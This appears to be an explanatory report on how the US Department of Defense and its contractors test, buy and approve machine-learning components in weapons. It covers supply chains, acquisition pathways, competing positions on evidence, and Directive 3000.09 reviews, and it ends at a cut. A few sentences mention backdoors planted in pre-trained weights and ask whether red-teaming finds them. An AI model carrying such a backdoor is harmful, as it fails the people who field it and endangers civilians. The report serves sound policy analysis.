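# How defense contractors and the Pentagon test and assure machine-learning components in weapons

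## Who builds, trains, tests and approves a weapon that contains machine learning

Some weapons now contain machine-learning models, for instance to find vehicles in a camera image or to fly a drone beside a crewed fighter. The company that assembles the weapon has often bought the model from another firm, which may have built it from a third party's data or earlier model. Before the armed forces receive such a weapon, somebody has to gather evidence that it will do what its users need and will not attack the wrong things. Engineers call this work assurance. In the United States, the companies share it with the Department of Defense (the Department, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War). The Department's portfolio for autonomy and AI is $13.4 billion for fiscal 2026, according to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo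 and Davis, 2026).

### How a learned component gets its behaviour

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A typical example is a recogniser that finds armoured vehicles in aerial images. Hand-written rules about how a tank's tracks, turret and shadow look from above soon fail on mud, camouflage nets and odd angles, so engineers train a recogniser instead. They collect images in which people have labelled the vehicles and set up a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. A training program runs an image through the network, compares the output with the human label, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts all the weights slightly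 to reduce it. After many repetitions, errors on these images become rare, and the engineers freeze the weights to produce the trained model.

In symbols, let xᵢ be an image, yᵢ its label, f_w the network with weights w, and L a penalty for a wrong answer. Training searches for weights that make the average penalty over N labelled images small:

(1/N) · Σ L(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The model learns to tell a tank from a tractor mostly from the N labelled examples. The formula does not describe a tank or directly limit the model's output for an image unlike any of those examples.

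Engineers check the model on a test set, which is data they kept out of training. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, says in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that a test set should be large enough to give statistically relevant results and should represent the data as a whole. A good score is therefore evidence of how the model will perform on similar images, but weaker evidence, or none, of how it will perform on others. The report gives a civilian example from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, where officials used a model to assess disaster damage from aerial pictures. They found that it struggled to tell types of dwelling apart, and they expected more errors in regions that the training imagery did not cover.

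Engineers can usually trace a failure in ordinary software. In April 2026 a prototype drone from General Atomics crashed in California. The company blamed an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity and corrected the software, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026). An inspector can follow a requirement about centre of gravity to the lines of code that carry it out. The code that runs a neural network is short and generic, and much the same code could run a network trained for an unrelated task. The network's behaviour is determined by its weights, a very long table of numbers with no requirement attached to any of them. Researchers have made progress in working out what parts of a network respond to, but this falls well short of a specification that an inspector could read line by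 line. Exhaustive testing is also infeasible, which Lugo and Davis list among the properties that set AI apart from conventional software.

### The supply chain of a notional munition

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, then dives on it. In a hypothetical example, the munition's camera feeds an image recogniser, which draws a box around each object it detects and attaches a class ("tank", "truck") and a score between 0 and 1. An outside supplier trained the recogniser, a subcontractor adapted it on government imagery, and an integrator installed it. The munition has two modes, which use the same weights. In the first, an operator picks one of the boxes on a screen, and the munition follows and strikes that object. In the second, the munition itself selects and attacks any object whose class is on a permitted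 list and whose score passes a threshold. If the recogniser labels a bus as a tank, only the first mode gives an operator a chance to notice.

First, a data firm gathers images. A labelling firm then pays people to draw boxes around the objects in them and name each object according to written instructions. The labellers often do not know what the model is for, and they do not learn what happened to doubtful cases, such as a half-hidden truck that one person called a tank and another left unmarked.

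An upstream supplier is a company that trains a model, or supplies its data, and sells or licenses it to an integrator or subcontractor. The firm that trained the munition's recogniser is in the best position to know the data, the settings of each training run and the versions that the engineers discarded. It normally knows little about the weapon, such as which camera it carries and how high and where the military plans to fly it. It may also have gaps in its knowledge of the model, because many developers start from someone else's pre-trained weights. Lugo and Davis point out that such weights can carry a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that an attacker adds during training and that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

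The subcontractor continues training the supplier's weights on a smaller set of government images, a step called fine-tuning. It can inspect those images, which may be classified, and measure the recogniser's performance before and after this step. Unless the supplier hands over the original training data, the subcontractor cannot check how many snow scenes it contained or whether it included images that are now in the test set. Such overlap would inflate the test score.

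The systems integrator, usually the prime contractor, combines the sensors, software, airframe or vehicle, and warhead into a weapon. It may receive the recogniser as a file of weights or as sealed software, with a description of inputs and outputs and a test report. It knows the system around the model, including how the camera blurs in a dive, how much the onboard computer compresses each frame, and where the engineers set the score threshold. Its access to the model's history depends heavily on data rights, which are the contractual rights to receive, use, modify and share data, software and models.

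On the government side, a programme office writes the requirements, signs the contract and pays. It is entitled only to what the contract requires the company to deliver, which can easily be less than it needs. This happened with Maven, a programme that uses computer vision to find potential targets in imagery for people to assess. Officials told GAO that the Department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities quickly, and that they then could not hold vendors to account for their weekly deliverables. They have since been adding metrics and model performance requirements ahead of follow-on contracts.

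Developmental testers then check the design against its requirements while engineers can still change it. Operational testers later have real users try the weapon in realistic conditions, and the independent office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges the results. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing. The two stages can overlap. The U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) describes an exercise in which an experimental unit of operators worked alongside the 412th Test Wing on a drone still in development.

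Government testers may see little beyond how the weapon behaves. According to *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), many research methods for testing models are inadequate for the Department's programmes because of the organisational gap between AI developers and government. For example, a tester who has neither the training data nor the weights cannot use a method that needs either. Access to the model would not be enough by itself, however. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a module's performance may not match how the system performs in operation. A munition can miss, for instance, even if its recogniser has an excellent score on still images.

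Finally, a milestone decision authority decides whether a major programme may pass from one stage to the next. Directive 3000.09 also requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons, so the munition's second mode greatly affects its paperwork. These officials work mostly from briefings and summaries. If the labelling firm's doubtful truck labels made the recogniser worse, the officials would learn of it only if people passed the information on through five or six handovers. At most of those handovers, no one has to pass it on unless a contract or rule requires it.

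### Separate suppliers in the Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force has made this kind of split deliberate policy in the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a programme for uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 it gave General Atomics and Anduril production contracts for the aircraft, and it aims to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade. It bought the mission autonomy, the software that turns a commander's instructions into manoeuvres, through a separate competition. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* calls this "software sold separately" and lists six vendors in the pool: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI are now competing in two six-month phases, and the Air Force plans to choose one primary provider by summer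 2027.

A government-owned set of common interfaces, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, makes the separation possible. Software that complies with it should run on either aircraft, whichever vendor wrote it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* reports flight tests with Collins software on the General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI software on Anduril's. Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests* describes a flight in which Anduril's aircraft completed tests under one company's software, switched to another's in the air, and then landed. Flight autonomy software is a separate layer beneath the mission software. General Atomics used it for automatic take-offs and landings, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy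 Software*, while the Collins package controlled the drone for more than four hours on commands from an operator on the ground.

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is in flight testing. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported in November that Shield AI's Hivemind software had flown several of the aircraft in formation and carried out air-combat tactics beyond visual range. *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that Anduril's aircraft fired a missile at a digital target in July, that General Atomics' did so in November, and that both are due to take part in an exercise called Emerald Flag this month.

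The scheme's flexibility also makes it harder to test. Two aircraft and six vendors make twelve possible pairings, before counting software versions, and the Air Force can order licences from any of the six vendors at any time over six years. A successful flight with one pairing is some evidence about another, but how much depends on what the two have in common. The Air Force has also tied the full licence fee to operator feedback and combat performance, which gives vendors a reason to produce software that works but no particular reason to document how they trained it. The June announcement does not specify which parts of the mission software are learned and which are hand-written, so the programme is firm evidence that different companies supply the aircraft and the software, but only indirect evidence about how machine-learning models are bought from outside vendors.

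A company's role in the chain can differ from one programme to another. Anduril and General Atomics build the aircraft and are also in the software pool. Shield AI supplies software for Anduril's jet, but it was the lead systems integrator when the Navy tried out autonomy on a target drone built by Kratos, according to ASDNews' *Shield AI Demos AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future CCA* (2026).

The Army has found that AI supplied separately from a vehicle can be expensive to license. Its XM-30 infantry combat vehicle will use computer vision for targeting, and officials told GAO of proposals to license the AI for around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have cost more than $500 million a year across the fleet. The Army turned that down and is looking for cheaper terms. Under such a licence, the vendor keeps the model, and the government has to deal with the vendor for as long as the vehicle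 is in service.

### Four ways of buying

In January 2020 the Department reorganised its purchasing into six "pathways", each with its own reviews and documents. A programme can combine pathways with approval. Three of them matter here, along with a type of agreement that falls outside the usual procurement rules.

Major capability acquisition is the traditional route for large weapons, with formal milestones and a decision authority at each. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the average time for the costliest programmes to deliver a capability had risen to more than 12 years, long enough for several generations of image recogniser to be replaced.

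The middle tier of acquisition is a faster route for prototyping and fielding, which skips many steps of a major programme and should take no more than five years. The Department plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of its most expensive middle-tier programmes. The route has not always been fast in practice. Eighteen of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, and GAO found that some programmes ended without anything fit to field. A learned component that performs well in a demonstration but has hardly been tested in bad weather could plausibly run into the same trouble.

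On the software pathway, a programme office first writes its plans, including a test strategy and a cybersecurity strategy, and then releases software in repeated short cycles. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made this the preferred route for all software development in weapons. It suits a model that engineers expect to retrain. Lugo and Davis took two hypothetical programmes, one AI and one conventional, through the planning documents and marked where official guidance gave explicit, partial or no support. Guidance on modular development and general cybersecurity was adequate, but the pathway's guidance on governing training data, tracing a model's origins and deciding when to retrain was weak or missing. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps. This was a paper exercise, and a capable programme office might do more than the guidance requires.

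Other transaction agreements cover research, prototypes and, under certain conditions, follow-on production. They are generally exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary government contracts. They appeal to firms that rarely sell to the government and worry about their intellectual property or special accounting systems. In July 2025 the Department signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. GAO has warned that the flexibility of these agreements comes with less accountability and transparency than regular contracts.

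The notional munition could easily use several of these at once, with the airframe on the middle tier, the recogniser on the software pathway and the subcontractor's adaptation under a prototype agreement. A requirement for training records might then appear in one set of documents but not another.

The Pentagon may also change who buys these weapons. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*), and in September he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command with powers like those of a military service. A memo obtained by Vincent sets 31 December 2026 as the date for consulting Congress on the command's acquisition authorities and 1 October 2027 for the command's initial operation (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

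## Five positions on what must be known about a model before it goes into a weapon

The integrator of the notional munition may have little more than a sealed recogniser and the supplier's test report. Those who build, buy, test and criticise such weapons disagree about whether the integrator needs more. Some would judge the weapon by its trials, and others want the training records too. The Department's present leaders worry more about delay than about gaps in the evidence. Several members of Congress and former officials care most about who judges the weapon. Human rights organisations argue that for some uses no amount of evidence would be enough.

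### Test the finished weapon

A commander who launches a munition needs it to hit the tank and not the bus. The most direct way to check is to test the whole weapon on both, in conditions close to those of a war, and count what it hits. If the weapon passes, it doesn't matter who trained its target-recognition model.

Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, holds a demanding version of this view. He told a roundtable that the military should "let the AI do it" once it can be confident that AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill. Air Force Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* reports that he wants the service to verify and test that the tool does exactly what its designers meant. He also wants the machine to start out better than people at their best. Kendall has flown in an F-16 under AI control, against an experienced pilot in another aircraft. Whenever the manoeuvring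 took the jet down to its 10,000-foot floor, the AI pulled up and went straight back into the fight. He concluded from watching the aircraft that the AI was at least as good as the best pilots at that task.

Armed forces already judge people this way. An air force makes a pilot fly in front of an examiner without reconstructing everything the pilot has learned. The method also works on a model from a supplier that refuses to disclose anything. It can catch faults that no training record would reveal because they arise only when the model works with other equipment and people, for instance when the camera blurs in a dive or an operator misreads the screen.

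Official operational testing rests on the same idea. The test is whether the system can accomplish its mission, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). Directive 3000.09 also calls for realistic testing, in a passage that Scharre (2023) quotes in a commentary on the directive. The Department of Defense manual for operational testers requires them to test the model inside the complete system and allows them to test it on its own.

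### Demand evidence about the model itself

Suppose the munition's recogniser mislabels 2 vehicles in 100 in trials over dry, open country, and a commander then wants to use the munition in snow. If the supplier trained the recogniser on thousands of snow scenes and measured its errors on others, testers have some reason to expect a similar error rate. If all the training images came from summer, the trial result is almost no guide to performance in snow. The trial looks the same in both cases, so testers can find out which one applies only from the supplier's records.

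In symbols, let q(c) be the share of missions that take place in condition c, and e(c) the error rate in that condition. The error rate in use is then

Σ q(c) · e(c)

A trial measures e(c) only for the conditions it includes. For other conditions, testers have to estimate e(c), most obviously from what they know about the model's training data.

Several research organisations that advise the Department argue along these lines. MITRE's *Enhancing Testing Evaluation of AI Enabled DoD Systems using MBSE* (2024) warns that good tests are hard to build or judge without clearly understanding what determines the model's performance. If the model is a complete black box, testers can work only with its inputs and outputs. The National Academies hold that existing test procedures do not translate directly to AI, though there are enough similarities that testers are not starting from scratch. CNAS's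 *Safe and Effective* (2025) notes that these systems are sensitive to their training data and calls for contracts that require companies to share design information. It also warns of "hidden AI", learned components that testers and users do not know are there. For example, a tester who mistakes the munition's tracker for ordinary software will not ask how it was trained.

Researchers outside defence have made the general case for evaluating both the process behind an AI system and its outcomes. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue that each is an incomplete signal of quality. They borrow a distinction from accounting, where an audit checks a company's statements and an assurance also examines the processes that produced them. They tried their method on a firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing tool, neither of which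 closely resembles a weapon. They assume that a better process causes better outcomes, which they call a widely accepted premise, and acknowledge that they have not shown it. The demand for training records depends heavily on the same premise.

Many companies object that such records would give away their intellectual property. The Army planned to require an AI bill of materials, a structured list of the datasets, models, software and settings a company used to make its model. After an outcry from industry, it settled in 2024 for a much less detailed summary card, Breaking Defense reported. Young Bang, a senior Army acquisition official, compared the card to a baseball card with statistics about the algorithm. An integrator could learn from such a card how well the recogniser scored, but might well not learn whether the training images included snow.

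### Field early and correct in use

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has declared speed the Department's priority. On 9 January 2026 the Department issued three coordinated memoranda. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, treats them as a single programme for AI, data and innovation. In the AI strategy published over his signature (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth told the Department to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

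He did not define alignment. AI researchers generally use the word to mean how well a system's behavior matches what its makers or users want. In a weapon, imperfect alignment could include attacking the wrong object. But much of the strategy concerns chatbots, software agents and planning tools, and it contains no separate standard for models that select targets.

Under the strategy, Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for future purchases. He listed test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring among the areas where the Department must eliminate "blockers". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Programme managers must insist on modular designs, with interfaces documented well enough for another company to connect its software without the prime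 contractor's help. The strategy does not require records of how a supplier trained its model. New contracts for AI services must also permit "any lawful use", so that a supplier's usage policy does not limit what the military may do.

Hegseth replaces trials with what he calls continuous field experimentation. Operators receive the AI, report back within days, and get updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Whether a system keeps its funding will depend mainly on measures of how much people use it and how it affects missions. Seven "pace-setting projects" are meant to show how this works, and each has six months to reach a first demonstration by its users. One, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology companies to find, test and scale up new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Open Arsenal, aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons in "hours not years".

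Other leaders have taken the same position. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. A later strategy for the Navy and Marine Corps repeats the trade-off between speed and alignment, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon’s new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expects autonomous weapons to be a "key and essential part" of American warfare, as quoted in Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026).

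The case for speed is strongest where soldiers are already under attack. A base without a working counter-drone weapon stays exposed while reviewers deliberate. Let h be the harm that a weapon would prevent each month, d the number of months that further testing would take, and r the harm from faults that this testing would have removed. Fielding the weapon now does less harm overall if

h · d > r

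In a war h can be large, and d is often long. But nobody knows r in advance, and the extra testing is one of the main ways to estimate it. Hegseth's answer is that the military learns faster by using a model than by testing it further, and his strategy calls for "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning and improvement". A supporter could add that a real enemy will jam, hide and deceive in ways that no test range can copy. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026), from a foreign-policy think tank, describes a plausible way for the US to overtake China by learning faster and replacing what doesn't work sooner. The approach would also suit companies that license software and update it often, since they would be paid sooner and could learn from real operations.

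The inequality does not account for who is harmed. Delay mostly endangers the side waiting for the weapon, but if the recogniser misclassifies a bus as a tank, the people harmed may be civilians.

Hegseth wants faster approvals, but he does not propose to stop testing. In a January speech he said that the Department now treats barriers in test and evaluation as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. His 28 September memo on counter-drone weapons requires approval authorities to count their own delays as operational risk. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (2026) reports that the memo also sets up a shared store of hazard assessments and approved safety measures for reviewers. The memo aims to cut the time it takes to approve connecting software to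 military networks from months to days or weeks, but only for systems that testers have already validated.

### Put independent checks into law

The company wants to sell the munition and the programme office wants to deliver it on time, so both have reasons to interpret a doubtful result favourably. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief under President Biden, argues that an outside office has to say whether "you tested right", because the programme's managers and the weapon's builders may not. He made the argument in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025), after Hegseth ordered deep cuts to DOT&E. Greg Zacharias, DOT&E's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, described its task as making sure that a test has the right design, that testers carry it out correctly, and that the data support the conclusions.

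Hegseth thinks DOT&E did redundant work and slowed the delivery of weapons. Kendall said that Congress regards the office as an "honest broker" and that its work adds value, but he also called it burdensome and thought scaling it back might make some sense.

A developer can spoil the test evidence for a learned component without intending to cheat. Engineers who can see the test images tend to keep the version of the model that does best on them, so the score overstates how well the model will do elsewhere. The Department's manual guards against this with an independent test set that developers never see. But the manual is only policy, which the Barrier Removal Board can waive. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump has also told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09.

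This is the main reason for putting the checks in a statute, which the Department could not set aside by itself. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill to do so in June 2026, and the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted most of it. Senator Adam Schiff proposed his own design and safety requirements in the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026). Support for legislation is compatible with support for the weapons, and the committee also urges the Department in its text to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

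### Keep machines from choosing targets

After the Department reissued Directive 3000.09 in 2023, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic proposed that states instead ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, but rules would require meaningful human control over them. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of war, also wants a binding treaty that combines prohibitions with regulation. According to Human Rights Watch, more than 70 countries consider such a treaty necessary and urgent. The United States has opposed negotiating one and prefers voluntary commitments.

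These proposals concern a weapon's autonomy, whether or not it uses machine learning. The ban would cover a hand-written program that chose human targets, but not a learned recogniser that only shows an operator boxes around possible targets.

Attackers have a legal duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, and Human Rights Watch considers human judgment essential to meeting it. In *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), it argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to do this, partly because they cannot understand subtle clues. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer guarding his animals, or a fighter about to surrender, and the difference may lie in a gesture. Testers could measure how often a weapon gets such cases wrong, but on this view a low average error rate cannot replace judgment about the person in front of the weapon. Human Rights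 Watch also objects to the Directive's aim of minimising failures, because a prohibition could bar a weapon from engaging at all.

At least one upstream supplier has set a similar limit on its own products. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Liang.

Kendall doubts that anyone could enforce a ban. In an excerpt from his book, *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons* (2026), he points out that nobody seems to mind automating everything up to the decision to fire, and that in a modern weapon this decision is a digital switch. A country could easily add a way to close the switch without a person. The notional munition's two modes, for example, differ mainly in whether the software waits for an operator. Inspectors would need detailed designs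 and very intrusive access to be sure which mode a country planned to use.

He would rather hold people responsible, from designers and testers to commanders and politicians. He also suggests that a designated official should test weapons and verify that they comply with the law, much as authorities certify that an aircraft is airworthy. His point about enforcement is mainly an argument against a treaty. Human Rights Watch also asks the United States for national legislation, and the United States can inspect its own weapons.

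### Which positions are compatible

Testers can run trials of the whole weapon and also examine evidence about the model, and the Department's manual requires both. Programme managers must give operational testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. The manual suggests judging a test's adequacy partly by how far the test data differ from the training data, which nobody can calculate without both sets. The two positions conflict when a supplier refuses to hand over its records. Someone who trusts trials could still approve the munition if it performed well in them, while someone who insists on the records would reject it or limit its use to the conditions in the trials.

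An independent judge can be added to almost any of the other approaches. Even early fielding could work alongside an outside office that reviews operational data and can withdraw a weapon. But early fielding fits poorly with a rule that the office must finish its work before anyone uses the weapon, or with a board that can waive such rules.

Early fielding clashes most with the demand for training records. If a new model arrives every few weeks, the supplier has to produce new records each time and somebody has to read them. Software could collect much of the material automatically, but reading it would still take time. The 30-day target is for the latest commercial models, however, and a small recogniser inside a munition might change far less often.

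Human Rights Watch's position makes the others irrelevant only for the weapons the group would ban. The group could accept the munition's first mode, in which an operator chooses the target, and the other approaches could then be used to decide how much testing and paperwork that mode needs. It would reject the second mode if the list of permitted targets included people, regardless of trial results or training records. If the list contained only vehicles, its answer would depend on whether the remaining human control was meaningful.

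### The factual questions that divide them

Part of the disagreement is moral, such as how to weigh a soldier's life against a bystander's. But much of it depends on questions that evidence could at least partly answer:

- How much evidence about a bought-in model reaches the officials who carry out a senior review, and how much do they leave to the contractor?
- Can engineers apply existing safety and verification standards to a table of weights, or do those standards depend on requirements that an inspector can trace into code?
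- How far do results from trials of a finished weapon carry over to conditions outside the trials, if testers know nothing about the training data?
- What can an integrator find out about a model it did not train, either through its contract or by examining the model itself?
- Does red-teaming reliably find backdoors and other hidden faults, or only the kinds of fault that the team thought to look for?
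- How much of the evidence behind an approval still holds after a supplier retrains, restricts or withdraws the model?
- Do independent testers find serious faults that contractors and programme offices miss, and how much time do they add?
- When a model fails, can a court or the government make the integrator or the upstream supplier pay, and does that prospect give them a reason to look for faults beforehand?

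## What a Directive 3000.09 review examines and what it leaves to the contractor

Directive 3000.09 is the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), and a later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved its replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The new version is 24 pages long, up from 15, and Breaking Defense lists ethical principles, a flow chart and a new working group among the additions. The core of the policy did not change, according to the Department's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

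The 2023 text of the directive probably still applies in December 2026, but it may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). That deadline passed on 3 September. On 23 September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the 2023 review as the current one, and no replacement seems to have come out since.

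Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to warn that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident in the hope that the host country would restrict American use of its bases and airspace.

### Which weapons need a senior review

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track, identify and rank objects and steer the weapon onto them. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. The definitions depend on who selects the target, so they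 apply equally to neural networks and hand-written programs.

Autonomous weapons need a senior review unless an exemption applies. The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from it:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only materiel, meaning equipment;
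- autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, under the same two conditions;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as a radio-wave device that stalls an engine.

Supervision here means that the operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A weapon in the second or third group could still kill someone, because equipment such as a crewed aircraft has people inside.

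Suppose the integrator sells two versions of the notional munition with the same recogniser. The first version only lets an operator pick a box on the screen. The opening step in the directive's flow chart exempts a weapon from senior review if an earlier approval covers it or if it is meant only for semi-autonomous use. This version is exempt on the second ground.

The second version can also attack any object whose class is on the permitted list. "Tank" is a class, not a specific group of targets, so this version is autonomous. The remaining questions in the chart are whether the weapon defends a crewed platform or an installation, defends an uncrewed vehicle, or uses only non-lethal force. The munition does none of these, so it needs approval before development and again before fielding. Keeping the operator-controlled mode does not exempt it, because the directive expressly covers weapons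 that have both modes.

The same weights could also go into an interceptor that guards a base under an operator's supervision. The interceptor would choose its own targets and would still be exempt. The directive would not cover the recogniser at all on an unarmed scouting drone, even if soldiers used its output to aim artillery.

One could also argue that the munition's second mode is semi-autonomous. The directive counts homing munitions that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. An operator might see a column of tanks on a drone's video, send the munition there, and let the recogniser pick a tank on arrival. The software would work exactly as before, and the case for skipping the review would rest on the operator's instructions. The argument is weaker if the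 munition circles for an hour, because a bus could join the column in that time.

Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's testing requirements and pass a separate legal review of whether they can be used lawfully. The Department has conducted these legal reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, according to Wood and Hamilton. Programme offices are supposed to document why an exemption applies, and commanders need approval to use an exempt weapon in ways its exemption doesn't cover.

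### The two approvals

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a system before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering, and all three officials must again approve. The table lists the seven findings they must verify at each stage.

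| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that operators and commanders can exercise it and use the weapon lawfully |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon keeps to the intended time, area and other limits, or else stops or asks the operator | No separate finding |
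| Risks to non-targets | The design and planned use take account of them | No separate finding |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures are in place, along with monitoring of changes in environment, data inputs and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including possible enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
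| Training and doctrine | No separate finding | Operators and commanders have what they need to understand the weapon's limits |
| Controls | No separate finding | Trained operators can readily understand them and can switch functions on and off |
| AI principles | Plans exist for following the Department's ethical principles for AI | The use of AI will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

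None of the fourteen findings includes a number. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets none itself. If the recogniser mislabels 2 vehicles in 100, the three officials must decide for themselves whether that is good enough for this weapon. They might reasonably accept it in open desert and reject it near a town.

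The first approval is tied to the start of formal development. In a major programme, that is Milestone B, the decision to begin full-scale engineering. In other programmes, it comes after the preliminary design review. Engineers may therefore choose a recogniser and build a prototype around it before any senior official has reviewed the weapon.

A company that develops a munition with its own money may avoid the first review, because the directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the Department will develop and field. In that case, no senior official would have to make a separate finding about risks to non-targets, but the directive's general rules on testing and lawful use would still apply.

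Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, whichever purchasing route the programme follows. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count, so it is somewhat unclear how the definition applies to the continuous field experimentation that Hegseth wants. The directive does not address a unit that takes the munition to a war zone as an experiment and fires it at the enemy, though it is hard to see how that differs from operational use.

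A working group prepares the reviews and, on request, advises programme offices about whether a weapon needs one. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, described it as a "clearing house" in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Its members come from the approving officials' staffs, the general counsel's office, DOT&E, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which issues the Department's guidance on testing AI. Members must be federal employees or serving military personnel, so contractors cannot join. DOT&E, which specialises in independent testing, and the CDAO can raise objections in the group, but the weapon does not need approval from either office.

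In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in the two stages may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require the Department to announce it. A waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. On paper, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could waive more requirements than the deputy secretary can under the directive.

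### What the directive requires of a learned component

The directive's general design rules and the ethical principles apply to training data, although it does not appear by name in any of the fourteen findings. An integrator that holds only a licensed model will find some of those rules and principles much easier to meet than others.

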